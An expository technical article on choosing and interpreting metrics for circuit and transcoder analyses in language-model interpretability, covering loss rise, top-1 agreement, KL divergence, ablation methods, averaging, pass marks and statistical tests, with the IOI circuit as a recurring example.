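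A simpler alternative is the percentage rise in loss. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) used it to compare autoencoders with skip transcoders, which add a linear path from the input to the output. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, the autoencoder raised the loss by 1.60% and the skip transcoder by 0.53%. If the model's loss were 3 nats, the rises would be 0.048 and 0.016 nats. With an ablated loss of 12 nats, both would recover more than 99% of the loss, and the threefold difference would almost disappear. With an ablated loss of 3.2 nats, closer to what removing one unimportant MLP might cause, they would recover 76% and 92%.

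In Pythia 160M, with 32 active features, plain transcoders raised the loss by 1.23%, compared with 1.10% for autoencoders and 0.73% for skip transcoders. The case for plain transcoders over autoencoders in that comparison rests on how easily people can interpret the features.

### Token agreement and long answers

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, measured top-1 error and KL divergence, and also had their replacement models write long answers. They studied what changes when further training turns an ordinary model into a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Beside each of the ordinary model's MLPs, they added a transcoder, called an adapter, that supplies only the difference from the further training.

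The table gives the top-1 error for a pair of 7-billion-parameter models, which is the share of tokens on which each version's top token differs from the reasoning model's. The test text was 5 million tokens generated by the reasoning model.

| Version | Top-1 error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 39.2% |
| Reasoning model with the ordinary model's MLPs | 28.5% |
| The same, with the sparsest adapter | 13.6% |
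| The same, with the densest adapter | 9.2% |
| The same, with retrained MLPs and no adapter | 8.5% |

The KL divergence followed the same pattern. The last row is an estimate of the best achievable result, because the reasoning model's original training data differed from the data available for the adapters. The densest adapter removes 68% of the disagreements in the second row, or 97% of those that retraining removes.

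The adapter's 90.8% agreement isn't comparable with the 50% for Anthropic's replacement model, because the adapter has to supply only a small part of the computation and the text includes tokens that are easy to predict. Even without the adapter, the ordinary model agrees with the reasoning model 61% of the time.

Token agreement also poorly predicted how the models behaved in long answers. The version in the second row agreed with the reasoning model on 71.5% of tokens but showed little sign of reasoning when it wrote its own answers. The adapters produced answers of about the right length, around 13,000 tokens on competition mathematics problems. If errors were independent, an error rate of 9.2% would make 100 tokens in a row without a disagreement extremely unlikely. Yet the 7-billion-parameter adapters lost only about as much benchmark accuracy as the version with retrained MLPs, and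 adapters for a 32-billion-parameter pair nearly matched the reasoning model.

One likely reason is that many disagreements are harmless choices between similar words, while a few tokens change the course of an answer. Hu and colleagues traced hesitation words such as "Wait" to about 2.5% of the adapter's features. Removing those features shortened the answers by more than half, without lowering accuracy on three of four benchmarks. An average over 5 million tokens gives such words very little weight.

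### Linear maps for facts

Top-1 agreement can also test a much simpler substitute. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether a language model turns a subject such as "Miles Davis" into an answer such as "trumpet" by something close to a linear map. If s is the model's internal vector for the subject at a middle layer, their approximation to the final vector is

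output = βWs + b

The matrix W is the derivative of the model's final vector with respect to s, averaged over eight examples of the relation. The vector b is a constant, and β corrects for the derivative's tendency to underestimate the size of changes. The unembedding matrix then turns the output into logits.

The test covered 47 relations on GPT-J, using only facts the model gets right and comparing only the first token of each answer. The map's top token matched the model's on 59% of facts, averaged over relations. Agreement exceeded 60% for almost half of the relations, but for the heads of companies no linear method exceeded 6%, although GPT-J named dozens of them correctly.

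In the second test, which was causal, Hernandez and colleagues used the inverse of the map to calculate how to change the vector for "Miles Davis" so that the model would answer "guitar". They then made the change and checked the model's top token. The table compares the scores from the two tests.

| Relation | Map matches the model | Edit produces the new answer |
|---|---|---|
| Superlative of an adjective | 93% | 97% |
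| Capital of a country | 84% | 94% |
| Sport a person plays | 78% | 90% |
| Person's occupation | 41% | 55% |
| Average of all 47 | 59% | 81% |

The edit succeeds more often, probably because the inverse map only has to move the subject's vector far enough in roughly the right direction, and the model's later layers then produce the answer. To match the model, the map has to rank the right token first by itself. The 81% therefore supports the claim that the map finds a direction the model uses, while the 59% is the better measure of how well the map can replace the model. Hernandez and colleagues also chose the layer for each relation to maximise the edit score, which favours the second column.

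The map's agreement with the model also depends on the scaling constant β. With β at 0, the map ignores the subject and gives the same answer every time, which still matches the model on 17% of facts on average. Agreement is 43% with β at 1 and 59% with β at 2.25, the value used in the paper. At 2.25, the map therefore achieves about half of the possible improvement from 17% to 100%.

They used a looser metric in their work on distracted models. For example, they stated twice that the capital of England is Oslo, then asked GPT-J to complete the same sentence. Across 11,891 prompts of this kind, the model almost never ranked the true answer first. But the linear map, applied to the vector for "England" or its equivalent, ranked the true answer first 54% of the time and in the top three 71% of the time. This test scores the map against the true answer, so matching the model's wrong output counts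 as a failure.

### N-gram rules

An n-gram rule predicts the next token from how often each token followed a given short sequence in the training data. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, used 378 rules based on up to seven preceding tokens. Each rule keeps a preceding token, drops it, or allows any token in its place. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule counts what followed exactly those words, and another counts what followed "the", then any word, then "dog". At each position, Nguyen chose the rule whose prediction was closest to the model's, then checked whether the rule and the model had the same top token.

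Nguyen mainly measured closeness by the variational distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the rules' probabilities. It is 0 when the predictions are identical and 1 when they have no token in common. It also equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the rules give to any set of tokens. The KL divergence from the model to the rules would often be infinite, because the rules give zero probability to many tokens.

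| Rules, with up to seven tokens of context | Children's stories: top-1 match | Distance | Wikipedia: top-1 match | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest sequence found in the training data | 56.7% | 0.466 | 43.9% | 0.600 |
| Best of 8 unbroken sequences | 65.6% | 0.381 | 52.8% | 0.483 |
| Best of all 378 rules | 78.0% | 0.274 | 65.0% | 0.388 |

The first row uses a procedure fixed in advance, while the other two use rules chosen after seeing the model's prediction. The first two rows draw on the same eight sequence lengths, from zero to seven tokens, so the 8.9-point gain on each dataset comes entirely from choosing the rule afterwards. Nguyen says the rules describe the model's predictions but do not explain them, because the method gives no way to predict which rule will apply.

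The top-1 match would be trivial if each token in the vocabulary had a rule that always predicted it with certainty, because some rule would then match the model's top token every time. The variational distance would show the poor fit. When the model split its probability evenly between two tokens, the best such rule would be at a distance of 0.5. Nguyen reports the distance partly for this reason, and it falls as the set of rules grows, so the better match isn't just a result of having more guesses. But a distance of 0.274 still means that, on average, the best rule and the model differ by 27 percentage points in the probability they give to some set of tokens.

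Nguyen's headline figures, 79% for the stories and 68% for Wikipedia, are for rules chosen by a different distance, the largest difference in any single token's probability. That distance averages 0.170 for the stories and 0.150 for Wikipedia, so the rules fit the Wikipedia model better by this measure, although top-1 match and the variational distance both show a better fit for the stories. Nguyen points out that two predictions that spread their probability thinly can't differ much on any single token, even if they favour quite different tokens. This may explain the reversal, because Wikipedia's next words are harder to predict.

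### The same outputs from a different computation

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), a preliminary note, shows how a transcoder can accurately imitate a layer's outputs while computing them differently. The layer outputs the absolute value of each number in a list. Two neurons per number are enough, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A transcoder trained on random inputs learns almost exactly these neurons.

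Olah then repeated one input in the training data, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder developed a feature that recognised this input and output the whole answer at once. The penalty on active features encourages this, because one active feature is penalised less than three. The transcoder had therefore memorised an input that the original layer doesn't treat specially.

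A simplified feature of this kind computes h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes h in all three places. For the input (1, 1, 1), it gives (1, 1, 1), which matches the layer's output. If the first number drops to 0.9, the layer outputs (0.9, 1, 1), but the feature gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The feature therefore reproduces the layer's output on the repeated input but not its response to a small change. Olah's remedy was to add a training penalty when the transcoder's derivatives differ from the layer's. In the toy model, this removed the memorised feature but slightly distorted some of the others.

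Cross-layer transcoders can also leave out whole steps of a computation. Another group of researchers built a two-layer network by hand to decide whether exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true. The first layer checks each pair, and the second combines the results. They then trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. With a strong enough penalty on active features, it reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features detected combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly, like a lookup table.

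The training penalty again favours the shortcut, because it rises only slightly when a feature that is already active also writes to another layer. If the feature's output vectors for two layers each have length 1, their combined length is √2, or about 1.4, while two separate features would have a total length of 2. A transcoder trained on the second layer alone can't use this shortcut, because it has to compute the answer from that layer's input.

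Real models show signs of the same effect. In GPT-2 small, the researchers found that a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders used similar numbers throughout. Ameisen and colleagues also describe a case in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other across several layers of per-layer transcoders, but the cross-layer graph doesn't show this interaction. The true computation in these models is unknown, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

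Goodfire compared its transcoder with a better-understood mechanism, the Greater-Than circuit in GPT-2 small, whose MLPs promote years after the start year. One of the transcoder's most influential features promoted years above about 60 almost regardless of the start year, so it would promote 1762 as the end year of a war that began in 1790. The transcoder might still compare years correctly by combining several such features.

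The transcoder's account of the two-layer network makes a false prediction about an intervention. If we stop the first layer's results from reaching the second, the network can never answer "true", but according to the transcoder's graph the answer shouldn't change. The transcoder still gets a perfect score on every output metric. Some researchers would worry about a different computation only if it led to wrong predictions on new inputs, but here the 16 inputs cover every case, so there are no new inputs to test.

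## Averages, normalisation and pass marks

After choosing a metric, researchers still have to decide how to combine the scores from many prompts, where to set the zero point, exactly what to ablate and what score is high enough. Each of these choices can change the figure a study reports for the same circuit.

### The order of averaging

Suppose a model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and a circuit's is 3 and 1 on the same prompts. The mean is 2.25 for the model and 2 for the circuit, so the circuit recovers 89% of the model's logit difference. If we instead calculate the percentage for each prompt before averaging, we get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%, so the circuit appears to overshoot the model.

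The 89% is also an average of 75% and 200%, but it weights each prompt by the model's logit difference, so the prompt with a difference of 4 counts eight times as much as the other. The 137.5% weights both prompts equally, which gives a lot of influence to prompts where the model's logit difference is near zero. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 3, that prompt scores 30,000%. One such prompt among 1,000 would raise the average from 100% to about 130% if the circuit matched the model exactly on the other 999.

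Prompts that the model gets wrong cause a different problem. If the example had a third prompt, on which the model's logit difference was −0.5 and the circuit's was 1, the circuit would have corrected the model's error, but its percentage for that prompt would be −200%. The mean of the percentages would drop from 137.5% to 25%, while the ratio of the means would rise from 89% to 125%.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* averages the percentages but first drops every pair of sentences whose denominator is 0.5 logits or less. An error of 0.1 logits can then change a pair's score by at most 20 percentage points. However, the average then excludes sentences on which the model's preference is weak. The median percentage would also describe a typical prompt, and a few extreme values barely affect it.

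### Re-measuring the IOI circuit

Miller and colleagues compared seven published studies and found that no two ablated their models in the same way. The studies differed, for example, in the size of the units they ablated and in whether they replaced whole components or single connections. Miller and colleagues then changed the test of the IOI circuit one step at a time. The published 87% is a ratio of means, calculated using mean ablation of whole heads at particular token positions.

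| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Take the percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use resampled values instead of means | Lower |
| Ignore the circuit's token positions | Lower |
| Average over more reference prompts | Higher |
| Use only prompts that begin with the repeated name | Higher |

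The effect of resampling was statistically clear for heads but not for connections. The last row compares prompts that begin "When John and Mary" with prompts that begin "When Mary and John". John is the repeated name in both.

The second row is the most surprising, because ablating connections removes more of the model than ablating whole heads. Ablating the heads outside the circuit leaves every connection between the remaining heads intact, including those missing from the circuit's diagram. Cutting these extra connections raised the score, so on balance they probably push the model away from the right answer. Miller and colleagues argue that researchers who describe a circuit as a set of connections should test it by ablating connections, which gives the IOI circuit a median score well over 100%.

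The type of ablation can even change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a program, so its workings are known. It computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same in every prompt. The circuit needs this connection under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under resampling, which leaves it intact. An earlier study had tested three search methods that use or approximate resampling against the zero-ablation circuit, and none recovered it fully. Versions of all three that work on connections scored perfectly when tested against the resampling circuit.

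### The spread between prompts

An average can also hide large errors on individual prompts. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on every prompt. One circuit recovers 87% of it each time. Another recovers 174% on half the prompts and nothing on the other half, where it has no preference between the names. Both circuits score 87%, whether we average the percentages across prompts or divide the circuit's average logit difference by the model's. Their average absolute errors differ, at 0.52 logits for the first circuit and 3.48 for the second.

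The IOI circuit has some of this problem. With the ablation method fixed, Miller and colleagues found that scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. The extreme values probably come from tiny denominators, but those can't easily explain the spread in the middle half. Miller and colleagues suggest that a circuit with very high and very low scores has been partly optimised to balance them out. If a search uses only the average score, a circuit that is right on each prompt has no advantage over one whose errors cancel out. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

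Some of the spread may be systematic, because the circuit works for one kind of prompt and fails for another. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this with prompts that put objects in boxes and then ask what one box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit they found using questions about the first object scored 93% on new questions of that kind and 27% on questions about the eighth. A test set with equal numbers of both would give an average of about 60%, which is far from either score. A researcher could get any average from 27% to 93% by changing the mixture.

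This happens in other cases too. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of prompt types, each pair from a single task, such as IOI with two people and IOI with three. The two types' circuits roughly matched each other's performance on both types in only 43 pairs.

### Connections that nobody selected

Bayat Makou and colleagues measured how much a circuit's accuracy depends on which connections the test leaves in place. In their copying task, the prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and the first five words again, and the model should then produce the target. The strict test keeps only the connections their search returns and resamples the rest. A looser test, which they regard as the usual practice, keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one among those returned. A first-layer head in Pythia 1.4B has nearly 400 outgoing connections, so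 if the search returns one of them, the looser test can keep hundreds of others.

They applied both tests to the "core", the connections that the search had selected in all five versions of the task. The versions differed in how common the words were. In Pythia 1.4B, the core's top-1 accuracy was about 12% on the strict test and 97% on the looser one, a gap of 85 percentage points. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the gap was 22 points.

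The paper summarises this as inflating circuit accuracy by up to 85 points, but that figure applies to the core. The full circuits in Pythia 1.4B already averaged 88% on the strict test, so the looser one could add at most 12 points. The inflation is worst for incomplete circuits, which are the most important to catch. The looser test is still reasonable for claiming only that certain components are enough, but it doesn't support a diagram of the connections between them.

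The circuits' accuracy also depended on the replacement values. With resampling, average accuracy was between 88% and 96% in the four larger models. With mean ablation, it ranged from 14% to 68% across all five models, and with zero ablation, it was close to zero in the three largest.

To check that the circuits were better than chance, Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each one with 100 random sets of the same number of connections. Every circuit beat all 100. A circuit that was just another random set would do this about 1% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But they didn't require the random connections to join up. A circuit in Pythia 1.4B keeps about 2.8% of the connections, so a random set of that size has about a 1 in 45,000 chance of preserving any given three-step route from input to output. Most such sets can hardly pass any information along, so beating them is weak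 evidence that a circuit is good.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* uses a similar baseline. When its circuits first reached 85%, they scored 86 to 94 percentage points above random ones, so the random circuits scored about zero.

### The 85% mark

The 85% comes from the 2024 paper in which Hanna and colleagues introduced EAP-IG. They wanted circuits that kept 1–2% of the 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small and recovered at least 85% of its performance, but they didn't explain why they chose 85%. They used the same mark to select the circuits they compared across tasks.

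*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) follows them by taking the smallest circuit that reaches 85%. This circuit contains 1.74% of the connections in Qwen 3 4B and between 7% and 13% in the other three models, so only Qwen meets both halves of the original target. The size limit matters because any model reaches 100% if we remove nothing. Rai and colleagues (2026) describe the usual mark as 80% or higher.

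Even a small increase in the pass mark, such as from 80% to 85%, can change which search method appears to find smaller circuits. Here are invented results for two methods.

| Connections kept | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 60% |
| 2% | 84% | 88% |
| 5% | 86% | 95% |

With a pass mark of 80%, A needs 1% of the connections and B needs 2%. With a pass mark of 85%, A needs 5% and B still needs 2%.

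What the 85% pass mark means also depends on the zero point, which for Hanna and colleagues is the model's score on the corrupted prompts. In their IOI task, the corrupted prompts make the two names about equally likely, so the zero point is a logit difference near zero, and 85% means roughly 85% of the model's logit difference. In their gender-bias task, the corrupted prompt replaces a word like "nurse" with "man", and the model switches from "she" to "he". If this changed the logit difference from 2 to −2, a circuit would reach 85% with a logit difference of 1.4, which is only 70% of the model's.

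Even with the same zero point, an 85% pass mark can allow very different errors. If the model's logit difference is 1, losing 15% of it lowers the odds in favour of the right answer by 14%. If the logit difference is 10, losing 15% lowers the odds by 78%, although the right answer is still much more likely than the wrong one.

Taking the smallest circuit above a pass mark also makes circuits for different tasks hard to compare, because they have different sizes. Hanna and colleagues' circuit for naming categories scored 61% on matching capitals to countries, but the capitals circuit scored only 20% on naming categories. They point out that the category circuit is much larger, which probably helps it work on other tasks. The gap between the scores may therefore be due more to circuit size than to how the two tasks are related.

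A pass also doesn't show that the circuit is a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed equal numbers of addition problems and box questions, then searched Llama 3.1 8B for one circuit with 5% of the connections. The table compares this circuit with circuits of the same size found using each task alone.

| Prompts used in the search | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 92% | −17% |
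| Boxes | 12% | 60% |
| Both | 92% | 70% |

Each task's circuit barely works on the other task's prompts, so the model seems to use different mechanisms for the two tasks. But the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. The two separate circuits together contain 98% of its connections, which suggests that the search simply combined them. The mixed circuit scores 70% on half of the prompts, but its two scores average 81%, which is enough to pass an 80% mark.

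### Area scores

We can avoid choosing a single pass mark by measuring performance at many circuit sizes, as the benchmark MIB does. It has two area scores: the performance ratio, which rewards scores above 100%, and the circuit-model distance, which penalises them. Suppose two methods score zero for circuits with less than 1% of the connections, but above that size one always scores 120% and the other 90%. The first method has the better performance ratio (1.19 against 0.89), but the second has the better distance (0.11 against 0.21, where lower is better).

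Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a much larger disagreement on MIB's own tasks. They compared their search method, JuntaLearner, with a rival, MAttr, on 12 combinations of model and task. MAttr had the higher performance ratio, mostly because its circuits overshot the model's score. Its average distance from that score was about 0.92, or 92 percentage points averaged over circuit sizes, compared with 0.24 for JuntaLearner.

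Both areas give the same weight to circuits with 1–2% of the model as to circuits with 50–51%, although nearly any method works at the larger size. Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose a "circuit recognition score" that favours small circuits by averaging over sizes on a logarithmic scale. If the scale runs from 0.1% to 100%, circuits below 1% get a third of the weight instead of less than a hundredth. The table gives the scores for the two rankings of heads in the earlier subject-verb agreement example.

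| Summary (higher is better) | Recovers early | Recovers late, then overshoots |
|---|---|---|
| Performance ratio | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| 1 minus circuit-model distance | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Circuit recognition score | 0.76 | 0.59 |

MAttr beats JuntaLearner on the new score in the MIB comparison, so the score doesn't simply favour its inventors' method. But it caps every result at 100%, so a circuit with three times the model's logit difference still scores 100%. MIB's distance compares the circuit's average with the model's, so a circuit that overshoots on half the prompts and falls short on the rest can still have a distance of zero. Publishing the whole curve, with the spread between prompts at each circuit size, would avoid most of these problems.

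### Statistical tests for circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) replaced the pass mark with statistical tests. They applied three strict tests to six circuits.

- **Equivalence:** the circuit should outscore the model on about half of the prompts, with anything from 40% to 60% allowed.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the rest of the network's scores should have no statistical relationship to the intact model's.
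- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one that the researchers had added at random.

Two of the circuits came from compiled programs, so their true mechanisms were known. The induction circuit in a small transformer copies earlier text, for example by completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley".

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
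|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstrings | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

No circuit from a trained model passed all three tests, and the two from GPT-2 small passed none. But a circuit can fail because of a small fault or a large one. The equivalence test counts only how often the circuit's logit difference is higher than the model's, not by how much. A circuit whose logit difference is 0.01 below the model's on every prompt would fail, while one that is 5 too high on half the prompts and 5 too low on the rest would pass. A circuit fails the minimality test if it has even one unnecessary connection. In this case the faults were substantial, since Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the Greater-Than circuit's connections and about 20% of the IOI circuit's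 with little effect on how well they matched the model.

A pass is also weaker than it sounds, because a circuit passes each of the three tests unless the data provide significant evidence against it. Testing on fewer prompts therefore makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real fault.

They also compared each circuit with random circuits built from complete paths between input and output, which are a better baseline than disconnected connections. They measured squared error on each prompt so that overshoots and shortfalls couldn't cancel. Although the IOI circuit fails every strict test, it and the Greater-Than circuit matched the model significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. The docstring and induction circuits beat random circuits containing 30%.

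When Shi and colleagues replaced signals with resampled ones, knocking out the IOI or Greater-Than circuit changed the output more than knocking out the entire model. This didn't happen with zero ablation. Researchers therefore can't set a pass mark as a percentage of the damage from knocking out the entire model, because that damage isn't always the maximum.

### What could justify a cutoff

Random variation can justify some cutoffs. When Rai and colleagues tested whether a circuit worked on another type of prompt, they counted a shortfall as a failure only if it was larger than the noise, which they estimated by repeatedly resampling the test prompts and measuring how much the score varied. A difference larger than the noise is a good reason to call two scores different. But we can't use the noise to decide whether 85% is close enough to the model, because with enough prompts we could measure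 an 85% score very precisely and still not know.

A study can also show that its conclusion doesn't depend on the cutoff. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried 11 settings for how readily their search would delete connections, and kept those for which no other setting gave both a smaller circuit and a lower KL divergence. Several settings remained for each model, so they chose one and repeated the analysis with the settings on either side of it. The circuits became two to three times larger or smaller, but the main measure of how well connections transferred between common and rare words changed by at most 5.5 percentage points. This check supports the conclusion better than an argument for any one setting would, and a study that uses the 85% mark could likewise repeat its analysis at 75% and 95%.

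If the claim is that a circuit explains the model's behaviour, though, the distribution of the missing 15% across prompts matters most. The circuit may have a slightly weaker preference on every prompt, or it may fail completely on 15% of them. Raising the pass mark doesn't remove this ambiguity when the failures are concentrated in a rare group, such as the IOI prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong.

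## Matching the metric to the claim

The right metric for a claim depends on what would prove the claim wrong. We can choose one in five steps.

1. Write the claim as a sentence that could turn out false. "These 26 heads explain IOI" is too vague. "On sentences from these templates, these 26 heads choose the same name as GPT-2 small" is testable.
2. List the departures from the model's output that would make the sentence false, and those that wouldn't. Choosing the other name would. Making both names 10% less probable wouldn't.
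3. Pick a metric that registers the damaging departures and ignores the harmless ones. For this claim it is top-1 agreement between the two names.
4. Add a metric with a different blind spot. Top-1 agreement doesn't show how close each decision was, so the logit difference on each prompt is a good partner.
5. Fix both metrics before looking at any results, along with the candidate set, the ablation, the zero point and the pass mark.

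We can easily test a metric before running any circuits by making one of the damaging changes to the model's own logits by hand and checking whether the score falls. If we swap the two names' logits on every prompt that GPT-2 small gets wrong, overall top-1 agreement drops by only 0.9 percentage points, even though the altered output reproduces none of the model's errors. We should therefore score the errors separately.

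### Why fix the metric in advance

A researcher who chooses a metric after seeing the results can often find one that the circuit passes. If a bad circuit had an independent 10% chance of passing each of five metrics, it would pass at least one 41% of the time. Real metrics are computed from the same logits, so they aren't independent and the true figure would be lower.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much such choices matter for IOI in GPT-2 small. It varied seven choices, including the search objective, the ablation and the metric, using only options from published code and following a plan timestamped before the main run. A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement about which layers perform the task and how many components they use. The most common statement (41%) was that the early layers perform it with many components, and the next (28%) was that the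 late layers perform it with few. Two settings picked at random gave different statements 73% of the time. Fixing the metric reduced this to 59%, while fixing any other single choice reduced it by at most about 3 points.

The metrics also differed in how often at least one circuit met the pass mark. This happened in 99.7% of settings for comprehensiveness, which measures how much removing the circuit damages the output, but in 22% for sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit does alone.

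The 73% probably overstates the problem for careful researchers. A third of the statements came from circuits with 10 connections, and the smallest circuits were right only about half the time, which made them too inaccurate to offer as explanations. Among circuits of equal size, the statements differed 27% of the time, but that average includes the very largest circuits, which all produced the same statement. For sizes up to 2,000 connections, the figure was between 34% and 58%, so using the same metric and circuit size would still leave a lot of disagreement.

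### Six claims and their metrics

| Claim | What would refute it | Main metric | Second metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| This component matters | Ablating it leaves the model's preference unchanged | Logit difference | KL divergence |
| The mechanism can do the task | It gives wrong answers | Top-1 accuracy over a stated candidate set | Top-1 accuracy over the whole vocabulary |
| It makes the model's decisions, errors included | It chooses differently from the model | Top-1 agreement, split by whether the model is right | Logit difference on each prompt |
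| It reproduces the full output | Its probabilities differ from the model's | KL divergence | Top-1 agreement |
| The answer is available inside the model | The answer ranks no higher than a suitable baseline | Rank or Hit@k | Effect of changing the internal signal |
| It gives one of several acceptable answers | Probability moves outside the accepted set | Probability mass | KL divergence within the set |

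**A component matters.** Heimersheim and Nanda compare five kinds of metric by whether they are continuous, track confidence linearly and ignore how likely the model is to produce a name at all. The logit difference meets all three criteria without qualification, and the plain logit of the answer comes close. But they also mark the logit difference as the metric most clearly open to false positives when a patch breaks the model. KL divergence can expose this kind of damage. In the earlier example of a patch that flattened the output, the logit difference showed 50% recovery, but the KL divergence from the clean run would have risen from about 1.3 nats to several times that.

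**The mechanism can do the task.** Accuracy is the natural metric because the claim concerns right answers, but it doesn't measure the rest of the prediction. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) in effect tests three claims with three metrics. It scores circuits by whether the correct token outranks a list of alternatives, adds KL divergence because accuracy alone doesn't show whether a circuit reproduces the model's output, and separately checks how often the circuit and the original model choose the same candidate. Circuit size should be reported too, since Heimersheim and Nanda would be more impressed by 80% of the performance from 1% of the components than by 90% from 10%.

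**The circuit makes the model's decisions.** Zhang and colleagues recommend splitting the prompts once by whether the intact model gets them right, then using the same split for every circuit, circuit size and ablation. They also recommend reporting the circuit's agreement with the model on each group, along with the number of prompts in it. They consider reproducing the model's errors necessary but not sufficient for explaining its behaviour.

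A claim that an explanation reproduces the model's full output can be tested with KL divergence and top-1 agreement together. KL divergence covers every token in the vocabulary, and top-1 agreement detects cases where two tokens are nearly tied and the top one changes without raising the average KL divergence much.

**The answer is available inside the model.** "Available" can mean that we can read the answer from an internal signal or that the model uses it. Rank supports the claim that we can read the answer, provided that we compare it with a baseline such as a list of common answers. Showing that the model uses the answer requires an intervention, since Nadaf found cases where only one of the two methods worked. Heimersheim and Nanda also suggest measuring internal quantities directly, such as how strongly a Name Mover Head attends to the indirect object.

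**Any of several answers counts.** The list of acceptable answers is part of the claim, so we should write it before seeing what the circuit produces. Otherwise we could easily add a synonym that happens to get high probability from the circuit. The total probability mass on the list stays the same when probability moves between accepted answers, so the second metric compares how the circuit and the model distribute probability among them.

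### Where the published advice conflicts

Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing many metrics, and trust the logit difference most when they conflict. They accept yes-or-no metrics for confirming a finished circuit, when "all metrics should agree". Zhang and Nanda also prefer the logit difference, consider KL divergence reasonable for finding circuits, and generally advise against using probability.

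Miller and colleagues are more sceptical of defaults. They think the ablation should match how a circuit is specified, whether by connections or by token positions. Beyond that, they say, "there often isn't a clearly correct methodology". Mueller and colleagues hold that no metric is perfect because the metric helps define the task, though they use the logit difference throughout their circuit benchmark.

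Some of this conflict arises because the pieces of advice serve different purposes. Zhang and Nanda were restoring one component at a time to find the important ones, and probability missed harmful heads because it was already near zero and could barely fall further. That is a good reason not to use probability for the first claim in the table. Probability mass can still be appropriate when 67 different years are correct, since the claim is then about probability.

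The advice to trust the logit difference when metrics conflict comes mainly from exploratory work, where small contributions matter and a threshold would hide them. If the claim is that a circuit makes the model's decisions, top-1 agreement should be the deciding metric, because a circuit can match the model's average logit difference and still have a different top token on some prompts.

Results from 2026 are harder to reconcile with the expectation that all metrics agree on a finished circuit. The published IOI circuit recovers about 96% of the logit difference but reproduces only 15% of the model's errors. A poor choice of replacement values doesn't explain the gap. When Zhang and colleagues trained constant replacement values to bring the circuit's output as close as possible to the model's, the circuit recovered 91% of the logit difference and reproduced 10% of the errors.

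Heimersheim and Nanda could reply that the metrics should agree only when the circuit is right, and that this circuit is unfinished. That is a fair defence, and it makes disagreement between metrics a useful warning. But it also means a researcher can't confirm a circuit with one convenient metric and assume the others would agree.

Agreement between metrics doesn't prove that the circuit is right. KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference all favoured the worse circuit in many of the pairs that Geng and colleagues compared. All three scores came from the same ablated runs, so if the ablation distorts a circuit's output, it can skew all of them at once. In that case, trying a second kind of ablation may be more informative than adding another metric.

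Researchers can follow the advice to compute many metrics without cherry-picking among them. They name in advance the two metrics that will decide the claim, then report the others whether or not they agree.

### What the IOI scores support

The IOI circuit has enough published scores to show how narrow each supported claim is.

| Published result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| It has 87% of the model's mean logit difference | The circuit's average preference for the right name is nearly as strong as the model's |
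| It picks the same name on 99.5% of prompts the model gets right | The circuit reproduces nearly all of the model's correct choices between the two names |
| It picks the same name on 15.2% of prompts the model gets wrong | The circuit fails to reproduce most of the model's errors |
| Its KL divergence from the model is 0.44 nats on one template | The circuit's full prediction isn't close to the model's |
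| Every head's removal, in some cases after removing others, shifts the logit difference by at least 1% of the model's | None of the 26 heads is idle |
| Removing the same heads from both can leave them 3.09 logits apart | The circuit lacks something the model can use |

Each claim holds only for the prompts and ablation used to test it, and these differed between the studies. The KL figure of 0.44 nats is also too high to guarantee much, because Pinsker's inequality only limits the average difference in the probability of a set of tokens to at most 0.47.

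None of these results supports the claim that GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects by running these 26 heads as described. Wang and colleagues have other evidence for parts of this claim, such as which words the heads attend to. They also used the circuit to predict that, if the model detects repeated names, repeating the indirect object as well should confuse it. When they added a sentence like "Mary had a good day" to the prompts, the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra mention was of John instead, it did so 0.4% of the time.

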